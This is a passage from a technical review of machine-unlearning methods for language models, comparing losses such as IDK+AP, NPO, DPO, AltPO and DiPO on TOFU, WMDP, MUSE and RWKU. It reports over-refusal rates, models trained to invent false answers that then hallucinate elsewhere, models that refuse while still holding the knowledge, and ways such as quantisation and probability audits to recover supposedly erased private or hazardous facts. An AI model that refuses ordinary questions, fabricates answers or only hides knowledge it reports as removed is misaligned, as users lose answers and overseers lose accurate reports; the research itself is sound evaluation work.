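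Utility can also collapse when the retain set doesn't shrink. *Preserving Utility in Continual LLM Unlearning via Orthogonal Projections* (2026) split TOFU's 5% task into five requests of two authors each and used the same 95% of authors as retain data throughout. With supervised training on refusals, the utility of a one-billion-parameter Llama model fell from 0.56 after the first request to 0.25 after the second and 0.04 after the third. With orthogonal projections added, it was 0.50 after the first request and 0.47 after the fifth. Utility after the first request was lower with the projections, so a developer who expects only one request may not want them.

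NPO failed for a different reason. Its utility stayed at about 0.55 when it removed 5% or 10% of the authors at once, but fell to zero within a few successive requests to remove 1% each, even though these removed less data in total. Yuan and colleagues traced the drop to the reference model, which they had replaced after each request with the latest unlearned model.

A short calculation suggests how this does damage. Suppose an answer originally had a log-probability of −5, and earlier requests about other authors have lowered it to −25. When a later request targets that answer, its log-ratio against the original model is −20, and NPO with $\beta = 0.1$ gives it a weight of 0.24. Against the latest model, the log-ratio is zero and the weight is 1. Replacing the reference therefore restores the full gradient-ascent weight at every request, however much damage has already accumulated.

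When Yuan and colleagues kept the original model as the reference, NPO's utility stabilised, though at a lower level than IDK+AP's. But the original model still contains everything people have asked the developer to erase, so Yuan and colleagues consider keeping it a privacy risk and a violation of the right to be forgotten. IDK+AP avoids this problem because neither of its losses uses a reference model.

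The dilemma may be less severe for NPO than it looks. Its loss needs only each answer's log-probability under the reference model, so a developer who still has the training examples could compute these once and then delete the model. This would not work for a retain KL, which needs the reference model's full predictions, or for knowledge whose source text nobody can identify.

### Tests by other teams

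The closest replication, *Attention Smoothing Is All You Need For Unlearning* (Zare Zade, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), supports the TOFU result. It used IDK+AP as a baseline and measured its utility at 0.76, 0.75 and 0.74 on the three tasks. DPO with a retain loss again scored 0.00 on the two larger tasks.

They report a forget efficacy of about 0.61 for IDK+AP, compared with roughly 0.75 in the original paper. The difference comes mostly from their use of a harmonic mean, which a single bad score lowers sharply. IDK+AP has one such score because the old answers kept an average probability of about 0.7 in the original experiments.

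Their own method, attention smoothing, trains the model to imitate a copy of itself whose attention is spread more evenly over the text, which weakens its recall of facts. Adding IDK+AP to it gave a utility of about 0.76 on all three tasks and a forget efficacy between 0.81 and 0.87. The combination beat either method alone on the 5% and 10% tasks, but attention smoothing alone did slightly better on the 1% task. So the AP loss seems to work alongside a method that suppresses the facts more directly.

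Zare Zade and colleagues also report the experiment with 20 real people, but their results are weaker confirmation. Their general test scores for IDK+AP and the other baselines match Yuan and colleagues' scores to every printed digit, so they probably reused those scores. They also leave out TriviaQA, the test on which IDK+AP had lost the most.

Results on hazardous knowledge are much less favourable. *Large Language Model Unlearning Under the Microscope* (Fan, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compares 12 methods on the biology part of WMDP, using Llama-3-8B-Instruct. It measures forgetting by how often the model's free-form reply implies the correct answer.

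| Model | Share of replies that imply the correct answer |
|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 0.70 |
| DPO with refusals | 0.24 |
| IDK+AP | 0.07 |

IDK+AP leaked less than DPO but ranked worst overall among the 12 methods when utility was included. DPO kept the model's ability to follow instructions and solve mathematics problems close to its original level. This reverses the TOFU result, where DPO collapsed and IDK+AP did not.

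Fan, Wang and colleagues blame the supervised loss, which keeps raising the probability of a fixed refusal, whereas DPO trains only a relative preference between responses. In support, they found that a few epochs of DPO before IDK+AP improved utility and preserved forgetting.

Another possible explanation is that the retain set was a sample of general Wikipedia text, while GPT-4o had rewritten the forget set as questions and answers. The AP loss is meant to teach a model which questions to answer. If the retain data contains no questions, the model can keep both losses low by refusing every question and continuing every passage. Fan, Wang and colleagues did not test IDK+AP with a retain set of ordinary questions. Such a test would show how much of the damage came from the lack of questions in the retain set.

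Gu, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Unlearners Can Lie*, also tested a method they call IDK+AP on WMDP. The trained model often refused in conversation but kept high accuracy on multiple-choice questions about the same material. However, they describe the training as supervised fine-tuning on refusals with LoRA and mention no AP term, so their results are weak evidence about whether the AP loss prevents wrong refusals.

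### Later losses against over-refusal

Most of these experiments infer refusals from low ROUGE scores, but *Unlearning That Lasts* (2025) counted them. It introduced JensUn, which trains the model to answer forget-set questions with "No idea" and matches its predictions to fixed targets on both the forget and retain sets. The test used 400 retain-set questions on subjects close to the forgotten ones, each in ten wordings.

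| Subject of the retain-set questions | Replies that refused or repeated refusal words |
|---|---|
| Space missions | 0.5% |
| Eruptions and earthquakes | 0.9% |
| Subjects close to the Salem witch trials | 2.8% |
| Subjects close to the Cod Wars | 9.0% |
| All 4,000 replies | 4.2% |

The phrase "No idea" never appeared, so a search for the trained refusal would have found no problem. For 88% of the questions, none of the ten wordings produced a refusal. These refusal rates are low, but the model had trained on the same 400 questions, and it could well refuse questions outside the retain set more often. Counting refusals before unlearning would also help, since the model may already have given some of them.

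*Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly* (2026) introduced a successor, JensUn++. Its retain loss starts as slowly as the retain KL does, so the method rebalances the forget and retain losses during training. The AP loss also starts slowly, but its weight on each question rises as a refusal to that question becomes more likely.

Both the AP loss and the standard retain terms use texts chosen in advance, so they may miss refusals the model words differently. *Decoupling Knowledge Forgetting and Refusal Learning in MLLM Unlearning* (2026), which studies models that handle images as well as text, has the model write its own replies to retain-set questions during training. A frozen copy of the model, with the correct answer in its prompt, then predicts each next token of the reply, and the loss is the KL divergence between the copy's predictions and those of the model being trained. If the reply opens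 with a refusal, the divergence is large at the first token, because the copy predicts the start of the answer there. The method also samples more retain-set than forget-set examples, to keep refusals from spreading.

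## Does a better replacement answer avoid the problem?

A model trained to give a stock refusal on the forget set easily starts refusing other questions, because the refusal fits any question. A specific false answer, such as an invented fact about one author's parents, fits far fewer, so in 2024 Mekala and colleagues kept the DPO loss but replaced the refusal with believable false answers. Their method, alternate preference optimization (AltPO), forgot well on TOFU without widespread refusals or gibberish. Experiments in 2026 on unlearning facts about real people suggest that made-up answers can also spread beyond the forget set.

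### Several false answers to each question

Mekala and colleagues have the model write replacement answers before unlearning starts. They show it a forget-set question with the true answer and ask for another version of the answer with different but plausible details. One TOFU question is about what the parents of the invented author Hsiao Yun-Hwa do for a living. The original answer is that her father is a civil engineer and her mother is unemployed. In one replacement the parents are a florist and a chef, and in another they are a dentist and a financial adviser.

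Each invented answer $y_a$ then takes the refusal's place as the preferred response:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{AltPO}} = -\frac{2}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{forget}}\,\mathbb{E}_{y_a}\Big[\log\sigma\big(\beta\,[h_\theta(y_a) - h_\theta(y_f)]\big)\Big] + \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{RT}}$$

The change also affects how much the model forgets. Suppose an invented answer starts with a log-probability of −20 and a refusal with −60. Even if the invented answer became certain, it would add only 20 to the margin, and with $\beta = 0.1$ the gradient weight would still be 0.24. A refusal that became certain would add 60 and cut the weight to 0.005. With an invented answer, more of the margin has to come from lowering the old answer's log-probability.

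Mekala and colleagues use five invented answers per question, because a model trained on only one may repeat that falsehood confidently. To keep the computation the same with the larger dataset, they train for two epochs instead of ten. The table shows the effect of the number of answers on TOFU's 10% task. Confidence is the probability the model assigns to its own responses to forget-set questions.

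| Invented answers per question | Forget quality | Model utility | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.06 | 0.62 | 0.87 |
| 2 | 0.10 | 0.63 | 0.83 |
| 5 | 0.74 | 0.62 | 0.78 |
| 10 | 0.25 | 0.63 | 0.65 |
| Retrained model | 1.00 | 0.62 | 0.89 |

The p-values make the differences in forget quality look larger than they are. With 400 questions, the four p-values correspond to gaps of about 0.09, 0.09, 0.05 and 0.07 between the truth-ratio curves. Confidence shows a clearer trend, moving away from that of the retrained model as the number of answers grows. Mekala and colleagues consider low confidence desirable anyway, because a developer could filter out answers the model is unsure of, but they do not test such a filter.

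### Measuring the answers themselves

A model can pass the forget-quality test while its answers are nonsense, so Mekala and colleagues add two measures of the answers. Forget utility is the share of forget-set responses that GPT-4o mini rates as coherent and consistent with the question. Cleanness indistinguishability uses a small classifier to estimate the probability that each response is not gibberish, then compares these probabilities with the retrained model's using a Kolmogorov-Smirnov test. Forget quality applies the same test to truth ratios.

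These are the results on the 10% task with Llama 2 7B. All three unlearning methods include a retain loss.

| Model | Forget quality | Cleanness indistinguishability | Model utility | Forget utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 2 × 10⁻²⁰ | 2 × 10⁻⁴ | 0.62 | 1.00 |
| NPO | 0.68 | 1.5 × 10⁻¹³ | 0.64 | 0.20 |
| DPO with refusals | 0.37 | 1.5 × 10⁻²⁶ | 0.59 | 0.65 |
| AltPO | 0.74 | 0.92 | 0.62 | 0.86 |

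AltPO and NPO score nearly the same on forget quality, but their models write different kinds of answers. When asked about the profession of Hsiao Yun-Hwa's father, the NPO model produced a string of word fragments. When asked about both parents, the AltPO model replied that the father was an actor and the mother was a military officer. AltPO's responses that failed the check usually did so because they contained a slightly altered name.

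The size of AltPO's lead over NPO is uncertain because the ablation table in the same paper gives NPO a different forget utility, 0.52, with the same forget quality and model utility. AltPO is well ahead on either figure.

Cleanness indistinguishability measures how closely a model's answers resemble the retrained model's, not how good they are. The model before unlearning fails this test on the 10% task, although the judge accepted all its answers. On the 1% task, DPO with refusals had a perfect forget utility and an average cleanness almost equal to the retrained model's, yet its p-value on the test was 7 × 10⁻⁶. Stock refusals probably all get nearly the same cleanness score, while the scores of ordinary answers vary.

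AltPO passed this measure on one model but not on a second, Llama 3.2 3B. There, forget quality was 0.51 and forget utility 0.86, but cleanness indistinguishability fell to 3 × 10⁻⁵.

The ablations show that the form of the loss matters as well as the replacement answers. Forget quality collapses without the term for the old answer. Mekala and colleagues also tried keeping that term but removing the fading weight, so that training raised the probability of the invented answers and lowered that of the old ones without limit. Forget quality was then 0.14 and forget utility about 0.49.

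In another test, a Llama 2 model that had never seen TOFU wrote the false answers. This raised forget quality from 0.06 to 0.44 with one false answer per question, but made little difference with five (0.71). One possible reason is that the fine-tuned model's false answers sometimes include true details. For a question about another author's parents, two of its five alternatives independently made the father a painter and the mother an author, which would be a strange coincidence if the model had made both up.

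### Preferences between next-token distributions

AltPO needs a model that can write suitable false answers, and its prompt is designed for question-answer data. Distribution preference optimization (DiPO), by Qin and colleagues, doesn't require written answers. It works on the model's next-token predictions, where the vocabulary already contains every alternative.

At each position in an answer, DiPO takes the model's logits $z$ and keeps the highest ones, covering at least 5% of the vocabulary. It sets the rest to zero to form a "memory vector" $m$, then builds two distributions:

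$$\pi_{\text{forget}} = \text{softmax}(z - \alpha m), \qquad \pi_{\text{memory}} = \text{softmax}(z + \alpha m)$$

The first flattens the model's top predictions, and the second sharpens them. Suppose $\alpha = 0.5$ and the filter keeps three tokens, "florist", "gardener" and "lawyer", with logits 4, 2 and 0.

| Token | Current model | Forgetting distribution | Memory distribution |
|---|---|---|---|
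| florist | 0.87 | 0.67 | 0.95 |
| gardener | 0.12 | 0.24 | 0.05 |
| lawyer | 0.02 | 0.09 | 0.002 |

On the forget set, DiPO prefers the forgetting distribution to the memory distribution. On the retain set, it reverses the preference. Qin and colleagues write the loss with four KL divergences, which simplify to

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DiPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\log\sigma\Big(\beta\sum_{t}\sum_{v}\big[\pi_w(v) - \pi_l(v)\big]\log\frac{\pi_\theta(v)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(v)}\Big)\Big]$$

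where $t$ runs over positions, $v$ over the vocabulary, and $\pi_w$ and $\pi_l$ are the preferred and dispreferred distributions. This is DPO's margin with an average over possible tokens in place of each response's log-ratio.

In the example, an update lowers the logit of "florist" and raises those of "gardener" and "lawyer", with "gardener" rising about twice as much. DiPO therefore specifies where the lost probability should go, which NPO does not. But the runner-up, here "gardener", gains most, so if the runner-up is a synonym of the old answer, the first updates favour a paraphrase.

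On TOFU, Qin and colleagues report that DiPO reaches forget quality of 0.99, 0.95 and 0.86 on the 1%, 5% and 10% tasks, with utility between 0.56 and 0.59. AltPO scored 0.92, 0.71 and 0.58 in their run. They describe the difference on the 10% task as a 48% improvement, but scores of 0.86 and 0.58 correspond to gaps of about 0.042 and 0.055 between truth-ratio curves, which is a very small difference. They also present the same DiPO scores as an average over five seeds in one table and as the best seed in another. DiPO's stability is more impressive. At the final epoch of the 10% task, its forget quality was still 0.84, while that of NPO with a retain loss had dropped from 0.45 to 0.17.

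Much of that result depends on DiPO's retain term. When the ordinary retain loss replaced it, forget quality on the 10% task was 3 × 10⁻⁵. DiPO's term sharpens the current model's predictions, so if unlearning has made a wrong token the most likely one on a retain-set question, the term could reinforce the mistake.

DiPO forgot less thoroughly on the news articles in MUSE. Scores closer to the retrained model's are better.

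| Model | Reciting forgotten text | Answering forget-set questions | Answering retain-set questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 58.3 | 62.9 | 54.3 |
| Retrained | 20.8 | 33.1 | 53.8 |
| NPO with a retain loss | 1.2 | 54.6 | 40.5 |
| DiPO | 31.7 | 53.2 | 51.5 |

DiPO preserved almost all the knowledge in the retain set but removed only about a third of what it should have from the model's answers on the forget set.

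Qin and colleagues also give examples of unlearned models answering retain-set questions falsely. Their AltPO model invented a name when asked for a true-crime author from Santiago whom it should still have known. Their NPO model also invented a name, so training on false answers is not the only possible cause.

### What false answers cost on real people

*RWKU* (Jin, Cao and colleagues, 2024) is a benchmark covering 200 famous people. It supplies no forget or retain data, so the model first writes its own texts about each person. The DPO baseline used a made-up description of the person as the preferred response and a normal description as the dispreferred one.

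Full fine-tuning of Llama-3-8B-Instruct with DPO lowered the score on questions about the forgotten person from 79.6 to 41.9, but it also lowered the neighbour-set score from 90.7 to 55.2 and the TriviaQA score from 53.5 to 25.8. NPO lowered the first score further, to 26.2, and did less damage to the other two, which fell to 72.6 and 41.2. Jin and colleagues concluded that rewarding a model for fabrication encourages it to hallucinate.

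Mekala and colleagues replied that this baseline had no retain loss, which keeps the false answers from spreading in AltPO. AltPO's unchanged utility on TOFU supports their argument, although TOFU covers only invented authors and a few simple questions about real ones.

Ye, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Hidden Costs of Counterfactual Knowledge Training in LLM Unlearning*, returned to the 200 famous people and included AltPO. They define retain cost as

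$$C_r = \frac{\text{accuracy lost on the retain set}}{\text{accuracy lost on the forget set}}$$

NPO, for example, lost 0.19 on the retain set and 0.57 on the forget set, so its retain cost was 0.33. The retain set consists of test questions about related people and works, which the model should still be able to answer. The last column gives the share of responses without hallucinations on HaluEval, a test built from general user queries.

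| Method | Forget set, Llama 3 8B | Retain set, Llama 3 8B | Retain cost, Llama 3 8B | Retain cost, Mistral 7B | HaluEval, Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 0.92 | 0.92 | – | – | 0.71 |
| NPO | 0.35 | 0.73 | 0.33 | 0.51 | 0.66 |
| Supervised training on refusals | 0.52 | 0.74 | 0.44 | 0.50 | 0.85 |
| DPO with refusals | 0.45 | 0.69 | 0.54 | 0.58 | 0.92 |
| AltPO | 0.28 | 0.53 | 0.61 | 0.71 | 0.45 |
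| DPO with false passages | 0.37 | 0.41 | 0.92 | 0.91 | 0.45 |
| Supervised training on false passages | 0.62 | 0.53 | 1.30 | 1.60 | 0.38 |

(The accuracies for DPO with refusals on Llama 3 imply a retain cost of 0.49, not the 0.54 that Ye and colleagues report.)

The three methods that train on falsehoods lose the most retain accuracy relative to how much they forget, on both models. AltPO does best of the three and is only slightly worse than DPO with refusals. It also forgets the most of any method, so if damage accelerates as forgetting deepens, this ratio overstates how much worse AltPO is than methods that forget less. Comparing retain accuracy at equal forgetting would avoid this problem.

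The larger problem is that Ye and colleagues' description of AltPO mentions no retain loss. If they left it out, they tested AltPO without the part that Mekala and colleagues rely on to limit the damage. They probably ran NPO without a retain loss too, and it did about half as much damage on Llama 3, so false answers seem more harmful than suppression alone when nothing protects other knowledge. Running AltPO on the famous people with a retain loss would show whether the loss protects other knowledge well enough.

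### Invented facts that contradict each other

Ye and colleagues give two explanations for these costs. The first is that invented facts often conflict. A model that writes each false passage separately may give Stephen King's birthplace as Beijing in one and Tokyo in another. Other conflicts are indirect, such as when details about a father and a grandfather can't both be true.

They looked for an effect on training by computing the gradient of the prediction loss for each passage about a person, then the cosine similarity between every pair of gradients. A negative value means learning from one passage partly undoes what the model learned from the other. The similarity was negative for fewer than 10% of pairs of true passages, compared with nearly half of pairs of invented ones.

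They then built a consistent set of falsehoods. A language model changed the person's recorded attributes together, so that a new birthplace matched a new country, and wrote 500 passages from the resulting profile. A text search rejected any passage that departed from the profile. Almost no negative pairs remained, and the average similarity rose to 0.69. Some of that rise may come from repetition, since 500 passages drawn from one short profile will resemble each other.

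The next table shows supervised training on mixtures of the two kinds of passage. The retain costs follow from the accuracies before unlearning.

| Share of consistent passages | Forget set | Retain set | Retain cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.49 | 0.57 | 0.80 |
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.58 | 0.82 |
| 75% | 0.53 | 0.62 | 0.77 |
| 90% | 0.51 | 0.63 | 0.69 |
| 100% | 0.38 | 0.57 | 0.65 |

Removing every conflict improved forgetting but did not change accuracy on the retain set. Ye and colleagues conclude that even a few conflicting passages spoil the result. Yet retain accuracy was highest when 10% of the passages still came from the conflicting set, and most of the reduction in damage to retain performance had already occurred at that level.

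Conflicts therefore explain only part of the damage to retained performance. Even with no conflicts left, the damage was about twice what NPO caused in the main comparison. Removing them also had a smaller effect than the unexplained difference between two runs of supervised training on conflicting passages, where the damage was 1.30 in the main comparison and 0.80 here. Ye and colleagues used one random seed throughout.

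Making the replacement answers consistent is an awkward remedy for AltPO, which deliberately trains the model on contradictory answers. For example, its answers describe the same father as a florist, a dentist and a chef so that the model does not settle on any one occupation. A consistent false biography would remove the contradictions but teach the model to state one falsehood confidently. Nobody has yet tested consistent answers with AltPO's loss.

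### Making things up about unrelated subjects

The second explanation is that a model trained to state falsehoods about one person learns to state them about other subjects, which Ye and colleagues call hallucination spillover. AltPO lowered the HaluEval score from 0.71 to 0.45 on Llama 3 and from 0.82 to 0.57 on Mistral, while NPO lowered it by at most 0.05 on either model.

Ye and colleagues define spillover as a higher chance that the model departs from the correct answer to an unrelated question. Ordinary loss of knowledge would also fit that definition. The comparison with NPO is better evidence of a specific effect, because NPO also hurt performance on the retain set but barely changed the hallucination score.

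The high scores for refusal training on Llama 3 need more caution. Ye and colleagues suspect that HaluEval gives higher scores to models that refuse too often, in which case the 0.92 reflects excessive refusal. On Mistral, DPO with refusals lowered the score from 0.82 to 0.72. The test therefore supports the claim that false answers increase hallucination, but it cannot show that refusals make a model more truthful.

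### When a false answer is the better outcome

If the aim is to match a retrained model, false answers about the forgotten subject are not a failure. *Position* (2026), a paper on what the term "machine unlearning" should mean, argues that unlearning is only meant to remove the influence of certain data, so hallucinations about the missing facts should be expected. *Per-parameter Task Arithmetic for Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2026) accepts false answers for the same reason. By this standard, AltPO's results on TOFU are a clear success. But retraining without the forgotten data should not make a model hallucinate more about unrelated subjects, so neither paper's argument excuses the drop on HaluEval.

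A believable false answer is attractive for privacy because it does not stand out as a refusal does. However, outsiders may also be able to examine the model's probabilities. *OpenUnlearning*, whose team includes two of AltPO's inventors, scored methods on membership inference attacks, which use a model's probabilities to infer whether it was trained on a text. AltPO scored 0.06 out of 1, the same as NPO and DPO with refusals, while SimNPO scored 0.63.

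AltPO probably scored poorly on privacy because it forgot too much. Its forgetting score was 0.63, twice the retrained model's 0.31, and text also stands out when a model assigns it an unnaturally low probability. The ranking of methods depends on how *OpenUnlearning* combines its scores, but AltPO's poor privacy score does not. DiPO also did badly on MUSE's privacy test, scoring 98.1 where the ideal is zero.

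If the aim is truthful answers, an honest refusal is better than an invented answer. Gu and colleagues count invented substitutes as dishonest and consider them more misleading than admitted uncertainty. In their example, a model that had undergone unlearning with RMU was asked about Vioxx, a painkiller withdrawn because of heart risks, and made up a description of it. *Risk-Aware Output Control Should be the Focus of Machine Unlearning* (2026) rejects the retrained model as a standard, because a model can misbehave even when its training data contains nothing to remove. On that view, the harm a false answer could do matters more than whether a retrained model would have given it.

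Ye and colleagues add that hallucination is harder for a developer to repair than excessive refusal, which extra training on unrelated questions can partly correct. They do not compare the two repairs in an experiment. Mekala and colleagues leave the choice between refusing and inventing an answer to whoever deploys the model. The choice hardly matters for questions about a fictional novelist, but for questions about a medicine or a living person, refusing seems much safer, provided the model still answers everything else.

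## Is the knowledge removed or only withheld?

DPO's loss depends only on how much the refusal's probability has risen relative to the old answer's, so training can nearly stop while the old answer is as likely as before. *Extracting Forgotten Prompts from Targeted Unlearned Models* (2026) describes DPO as changing which output the model prefers rather than removing the parameters that hold the fact. NPO lowers the old answer's probability, but the fact may survive in other wordings or in the model's internal activations. *Do LLMs Really Forget?* (2026) conjectures that this is true of existing methods in general.

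The retrained model is the natural standard here too. If the knowledge is gone, the unlearned model should resemble the retrained one in the probabilities it gives the old answers, its replies to questions in other formats, and its activations. It should also recover the facts no more readily than the retrained model after further training or after quantisation, which stores the weights at lower precision to save memory. A model that only withholds the knowledge will fail at least one of these tests.

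### The probability of the old answer

The easiest test is to check the probabilities the model assigns to the old answers. Fan and colleagues report them for TOFU's 5% task, alongside those of a retrained model.

| Model | Average probability of the old answers |
|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 0.99 |
| Retrained | 0.15 |
| Supervised training on refusals | 0.60 |
| NPO | 0.06 |
| SimNPO | 0.03 |

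Refusal training leaves knowledge behind. Earlier DPO and KTO runs on the same task, by other teams, each averaged 0.49, which is somewhat lower but still more than three times the retrained model's average. NPO and SimNPO (the variant without a reference model) average less than the retrained model, so they suppress these exact wordings more than necessary.

However, a low probability does not show that the model behaves like a retrained one. In *Loss is Not Behavior* (October 2026), Zhao, Mohammadi Amiri and Magdon-Ismail made small image classifiers forget one handwritten digit. Four methods, including NPO and SimNPO, ended with zero accuracy and nearly the same loss (4.37 to 4.40) on the forgotten images. Yet the typical distance between their raw outputs and the retrained model's was 0.009 for SimNPO, 0.032 for NPO and 0.509 for a method that projects its updates.

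Their theory suggests why. For linear regression with a single forgotten example, their approximate formula for NPO and SimNPO reduces to

$$\text{gap from the retrained output} = \frac{a\,w}{1 - a\,w}\;e$$

where $e$ is the retrained model's own error on the example and $w$ is the method's gradient weight. The number $a$ (with $aw<1$) grows with the weight on forgetting and with how distinctive the example is compared with the retain set. If $a = 0.5$ and $w = 1$, the gap is as large as the error itself, so the unlearned model is wrong by twice as much as the retrained one. With $w = 0.1$, the gap is only 5% of the error. The forgetting term therefore pushes the model past its target unless the weight fades almost completely.

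SimNPO's weight had fallen to about 0.0001 in the digit experiment, so the retain loss dominated training. When Zhao and colleagues swapped the two methods' $\beta$ values, the results swapped too, so the setting mattered more than the choice of objective. The evidence for language models is weaker. On TOFU, scores based on the same theory modestly predicted which retain-set answers unlearning would disturb most (rank correlations of 0.26 to 0.49), about as well as each example's loss did.

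### The same fact in another format

In *Not All Data Are Unlearned Equally*, Krishnan, Reddy and Mosbach (2025) tested whether a model that can no longer answer questions about a fact also loses that fact in other contexts. They trained GPT-2 models with 20 to 210 million parameters from scratch on 10,000 invented biographies, showing some ten times as often as the rest. They then applied unlearning to questions about the people and checked whether the models could still complete the biographies.

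With gradient ascent on the smallest model, accuracy on the targeted questions fell below 20% for both frequent and rare biographies, but the model still completed the frequent ones about 20 percentage points more accurately than the rare ones. SimNPO showed the same pattern. Under supervised training on refusals, biography completion never fell below 98%, however often the biography had appeared. The model had learned to answer questions with "I don't know" but could still write out the answer in a sentence.

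Krishnan and colleagues point out that these models had never seen the words "I don't know" before unlearning and probably memorised them as a response. Chat models already use refusals, so the split between formats might be less extreme in them. But they found a similar gap with real facts in OLMo, a seven-billion-parameter model whose training data is public. Where unlearning did stop the model from producing a frequent fact, the model's score for judging the same fact true or false stayed at 99% or more of its starting value. Scores for rare facts fell further on both tests.

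Experiments on TOFU are likely to overstate how well unlearning would work on widely repeated facts. The model learns every TOFU fact from the same small dataset and is trained on each only a few times, whereas a famous person's birthplace appears in thousands of documents.

Private details are a stricter test because each has only one correct value. For *On the Recoverability of Private Information Unlearning in Large Language Models* (August 2026), Hu, Tian and colleagues invented 400 people, each with a birth year, blood type, postcode and social insurance number. They fine-tuned two models on these details, applied five unlearning methods, and audited the results using the models' next-token probabilities. One method was what TOFU calls "preference optimization", which is supervised training on refusals, not DPO. The table gives its average error on the forgotten details, from 0 (all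 correct) to 1.

| Detail | Error in ordinary replies | Error under the audit |
|---|---|---|
| Blood type | 0.85 | 0.10 |
| Birth year | 0.82 | 0.03 |
| Postcode | 0.47 | 0.13 |
| Social insurance number | 0.53 | 0.33 |

The refusals hid almost all of the model's knowledge of blood types and birth years but removed very little of it. The postcode result is weaker evidence of hiding. A random postcode would have an error of about 0.93, while the model's ordinary replies scored 0.47, so they still revealed a good deal.

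NPO appeared to forget less, with an error of only 0.55 on birth years, but the basic audit recovered little more. A wider search for postcodes and insurance numbers still came closer to the truth than random guessing. Gradient ascent with a KL penalty appeared to have removed the postcodes completely, but the audit recovered 97% of them. These results are convincing because the same audit recovered nothing useful from a retrained model. The postcode and insurance-number tests covered only five people each, so the exact percentages deserve less weight.

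### What the activations show

*Measuring the Depth of LLM Unlearning via Activation Patching* proposes a direct measure of what remains inside a model. While the unlearned model reads a forget-set question, the researchers copy its activations at one layer into the original model, which still knows how to turn them into an answer. If the fact is missing from those activations, the original model's log-probability for the answer drops. They compare that drop with the one the retrained model's activations cause:

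$$\text{erasure at a layer} = \frac{\text{drop with the unlearned model's activations}}{\text{drop with the retrained model's activations}}$$

Suppose the retrained model's activations lower the log-probability by 2.0 and the unlearned model's lower it by 0.5. The erasure at that layer is then 0.5/2.0 = 0.25, so most of the knowledge is still there. The full score is an average over layers, with more weight on those that hold more of the fact. It runs from 0 (intact) to 1 (erased). A model trained on half of the forget set scored 0.50, the expected value.

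The score was tested on 150 unlearned models from eight methods, including DPO with refusals, NPO, SimNPO and AltPO. It was slightly better than the truth ratio at detecting whether a model had seen the forget data, and far more stable when the models were briefly retrained. Even within a single method, erasure was deeper for some kinds of question than for others, so an average can hide facts that survived.

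*The Geometry of Ignorance* (Peleg, Alsheich and colleagues, November 2026) tests whether a model contains knowledge of a subject, without needing a retrained model. It computes the difference between the model's activations on a question, such as one about Harry Potter, and on the same question with the names replaced. Across many questions, these differences should point in similar directions if the model contains knowledge of the subject and scatter if it doesn't. In all ten models tested, the differences scattered less for Harry Potter than for TOFU's invented authors.

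Peleg and colleagues then applied gradient ascent, DPO, NPO, NPO with a retain KL and RMU to three models with seven or eight billion parameters. The unlearning target was Harry Potter, Star Wars or Shakespeare. These are some of their results for Llama 3 8B. Scatter ranges from 0 to 2. Llama 3 8B scored 1.27 on the invented authors, at a layer chosen by a different rule.

| Method | Harry Potter, ROUGE | Harry Potter, scatter | Star Wars, ROUGE | Star Wars, scatter | Shakespeare, ROUGE | Shakespeare, scatter |
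|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 0.06 | 0.59 | 0.11 | 0.53 | 0.07 | 0.42 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.00 | 0.53 | 0.00 | 0.80 | 0.00 | 0.75 |
| DPO | 0.00 | 0.55 | 0.02 | 0.65 | 0.00 | 0.33 |
| NPO | 0.11 | 0.57 | 0.17 | 0.54 | 0.10 | 0.33 |

After DPO, the model gave almost none of the expected answers, while scatter rose for one subject and fell for the other two. This fits the view that DPO changes the output but leaves the knowledge in place. Peleg and colleagues draw the same conclusion about gradient ascent, but their figures support it only for Harry Potter, because scatter rose a lot for the other two subjects.

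They also ran four tests of whether the knowledge could be recovered. In one that acts on the activations, DPO models scored between 0.62 and 0.91 in all nine runs (0.5 is chance), while gradient ascent never scored above chance. On Llama 3, though, correct answer words were still far rarer under this test than before unlearning. Scatter best predicted recovery from worked examples in the prompt (rank correlation −0.51), but that test recovered almost nothing from any method.

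Three problems limit what the study shows about preference losses. First, its DPO uses retain-set answers as the preferred responses, so it does not test refusals. Second, ROUGE scores were so low before unlearning that five of the nine unmodified models already met the study's threshold for successful forgetting, a score below 0.10. Third, the NPO results may not reflect NPO, because the printed loss has the wrong sign in its exponent and minimising it would make the old answers more likely. The sign could be a misprint, but ROUGE on the forget set rose in seven of the nine NPO runs. If a model never stopped giving the old answers, an intact representation does not show that the knowledge was withheld.

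### Quantisation

Developers often quantise a model as the last step before release. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) showed in *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* that this can unintentionally undo unlearning. They tested gradient ascent and NPO on MUSE, each alone, with a retain loss, and with a retain KL term. The versions with a retain term kept an average of 21% of the knowledge they were supposed to lose, which rose to 83% after 4-bit quantisation.

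The explanation is that unlearning barely moves the weights. Quantisation to $N$ bits rounds each weight to a multiple of

$$\Delta = \frac{\max|w|}{2^{N-1}}$$

where the maximum is over a block of weights. If the largest weight is 0.8, the step is 0.1 at four bits and about 0.006 at eight. Suppose unlearning changes a weight by 0.004. At four bits, the old and new values round to the same number about 96% of the time, so the compressed model is nearly the same as if unlearning had never happened. At eight bits, most such changes survive.

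Unlearning typically uses a peak learning rate of $10^{-5}$ or less, compared with $3\times10^{-4}$ for the original training of Llama 3 8B, and a retain term further limits how much the weights change. Zhang, Wang and colleagues applied a higher learning rate only to the parts of the model most involved in the forgotten data. This reduced recovery of the forgotten knowledge, but the results were very sensitive to the settings.

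*Fast Unlearning at Scale via Margin Self-Correction* (2026) repeated the test with SimNPO included. The table shows how much of the forgotten text the models could recite, before and after 4-bit quantisation.

| Method | MUSE News | MUSE Books |
|---|---|---|
| NPO | 0.0 → 14.6 | 0.0 → 4.7 |
| NPO with a retain KL | 6.3 → 39.4 | 0.0 → 49.2 |
| SimNPO | 8.0 → 37.6 | 0.0 → 71.3 |

On Books, a retrained model, which is the ideal, scores about 14. SimNPO went from scoring below that to reproducing much of the text again. NPO alone held up best, but in earlier tests on MUSE it left the model unable to answer any questions. Adding a retain term is the standard remedy for such excessive ignorance, but it also makes the unlearning easier to reverse.

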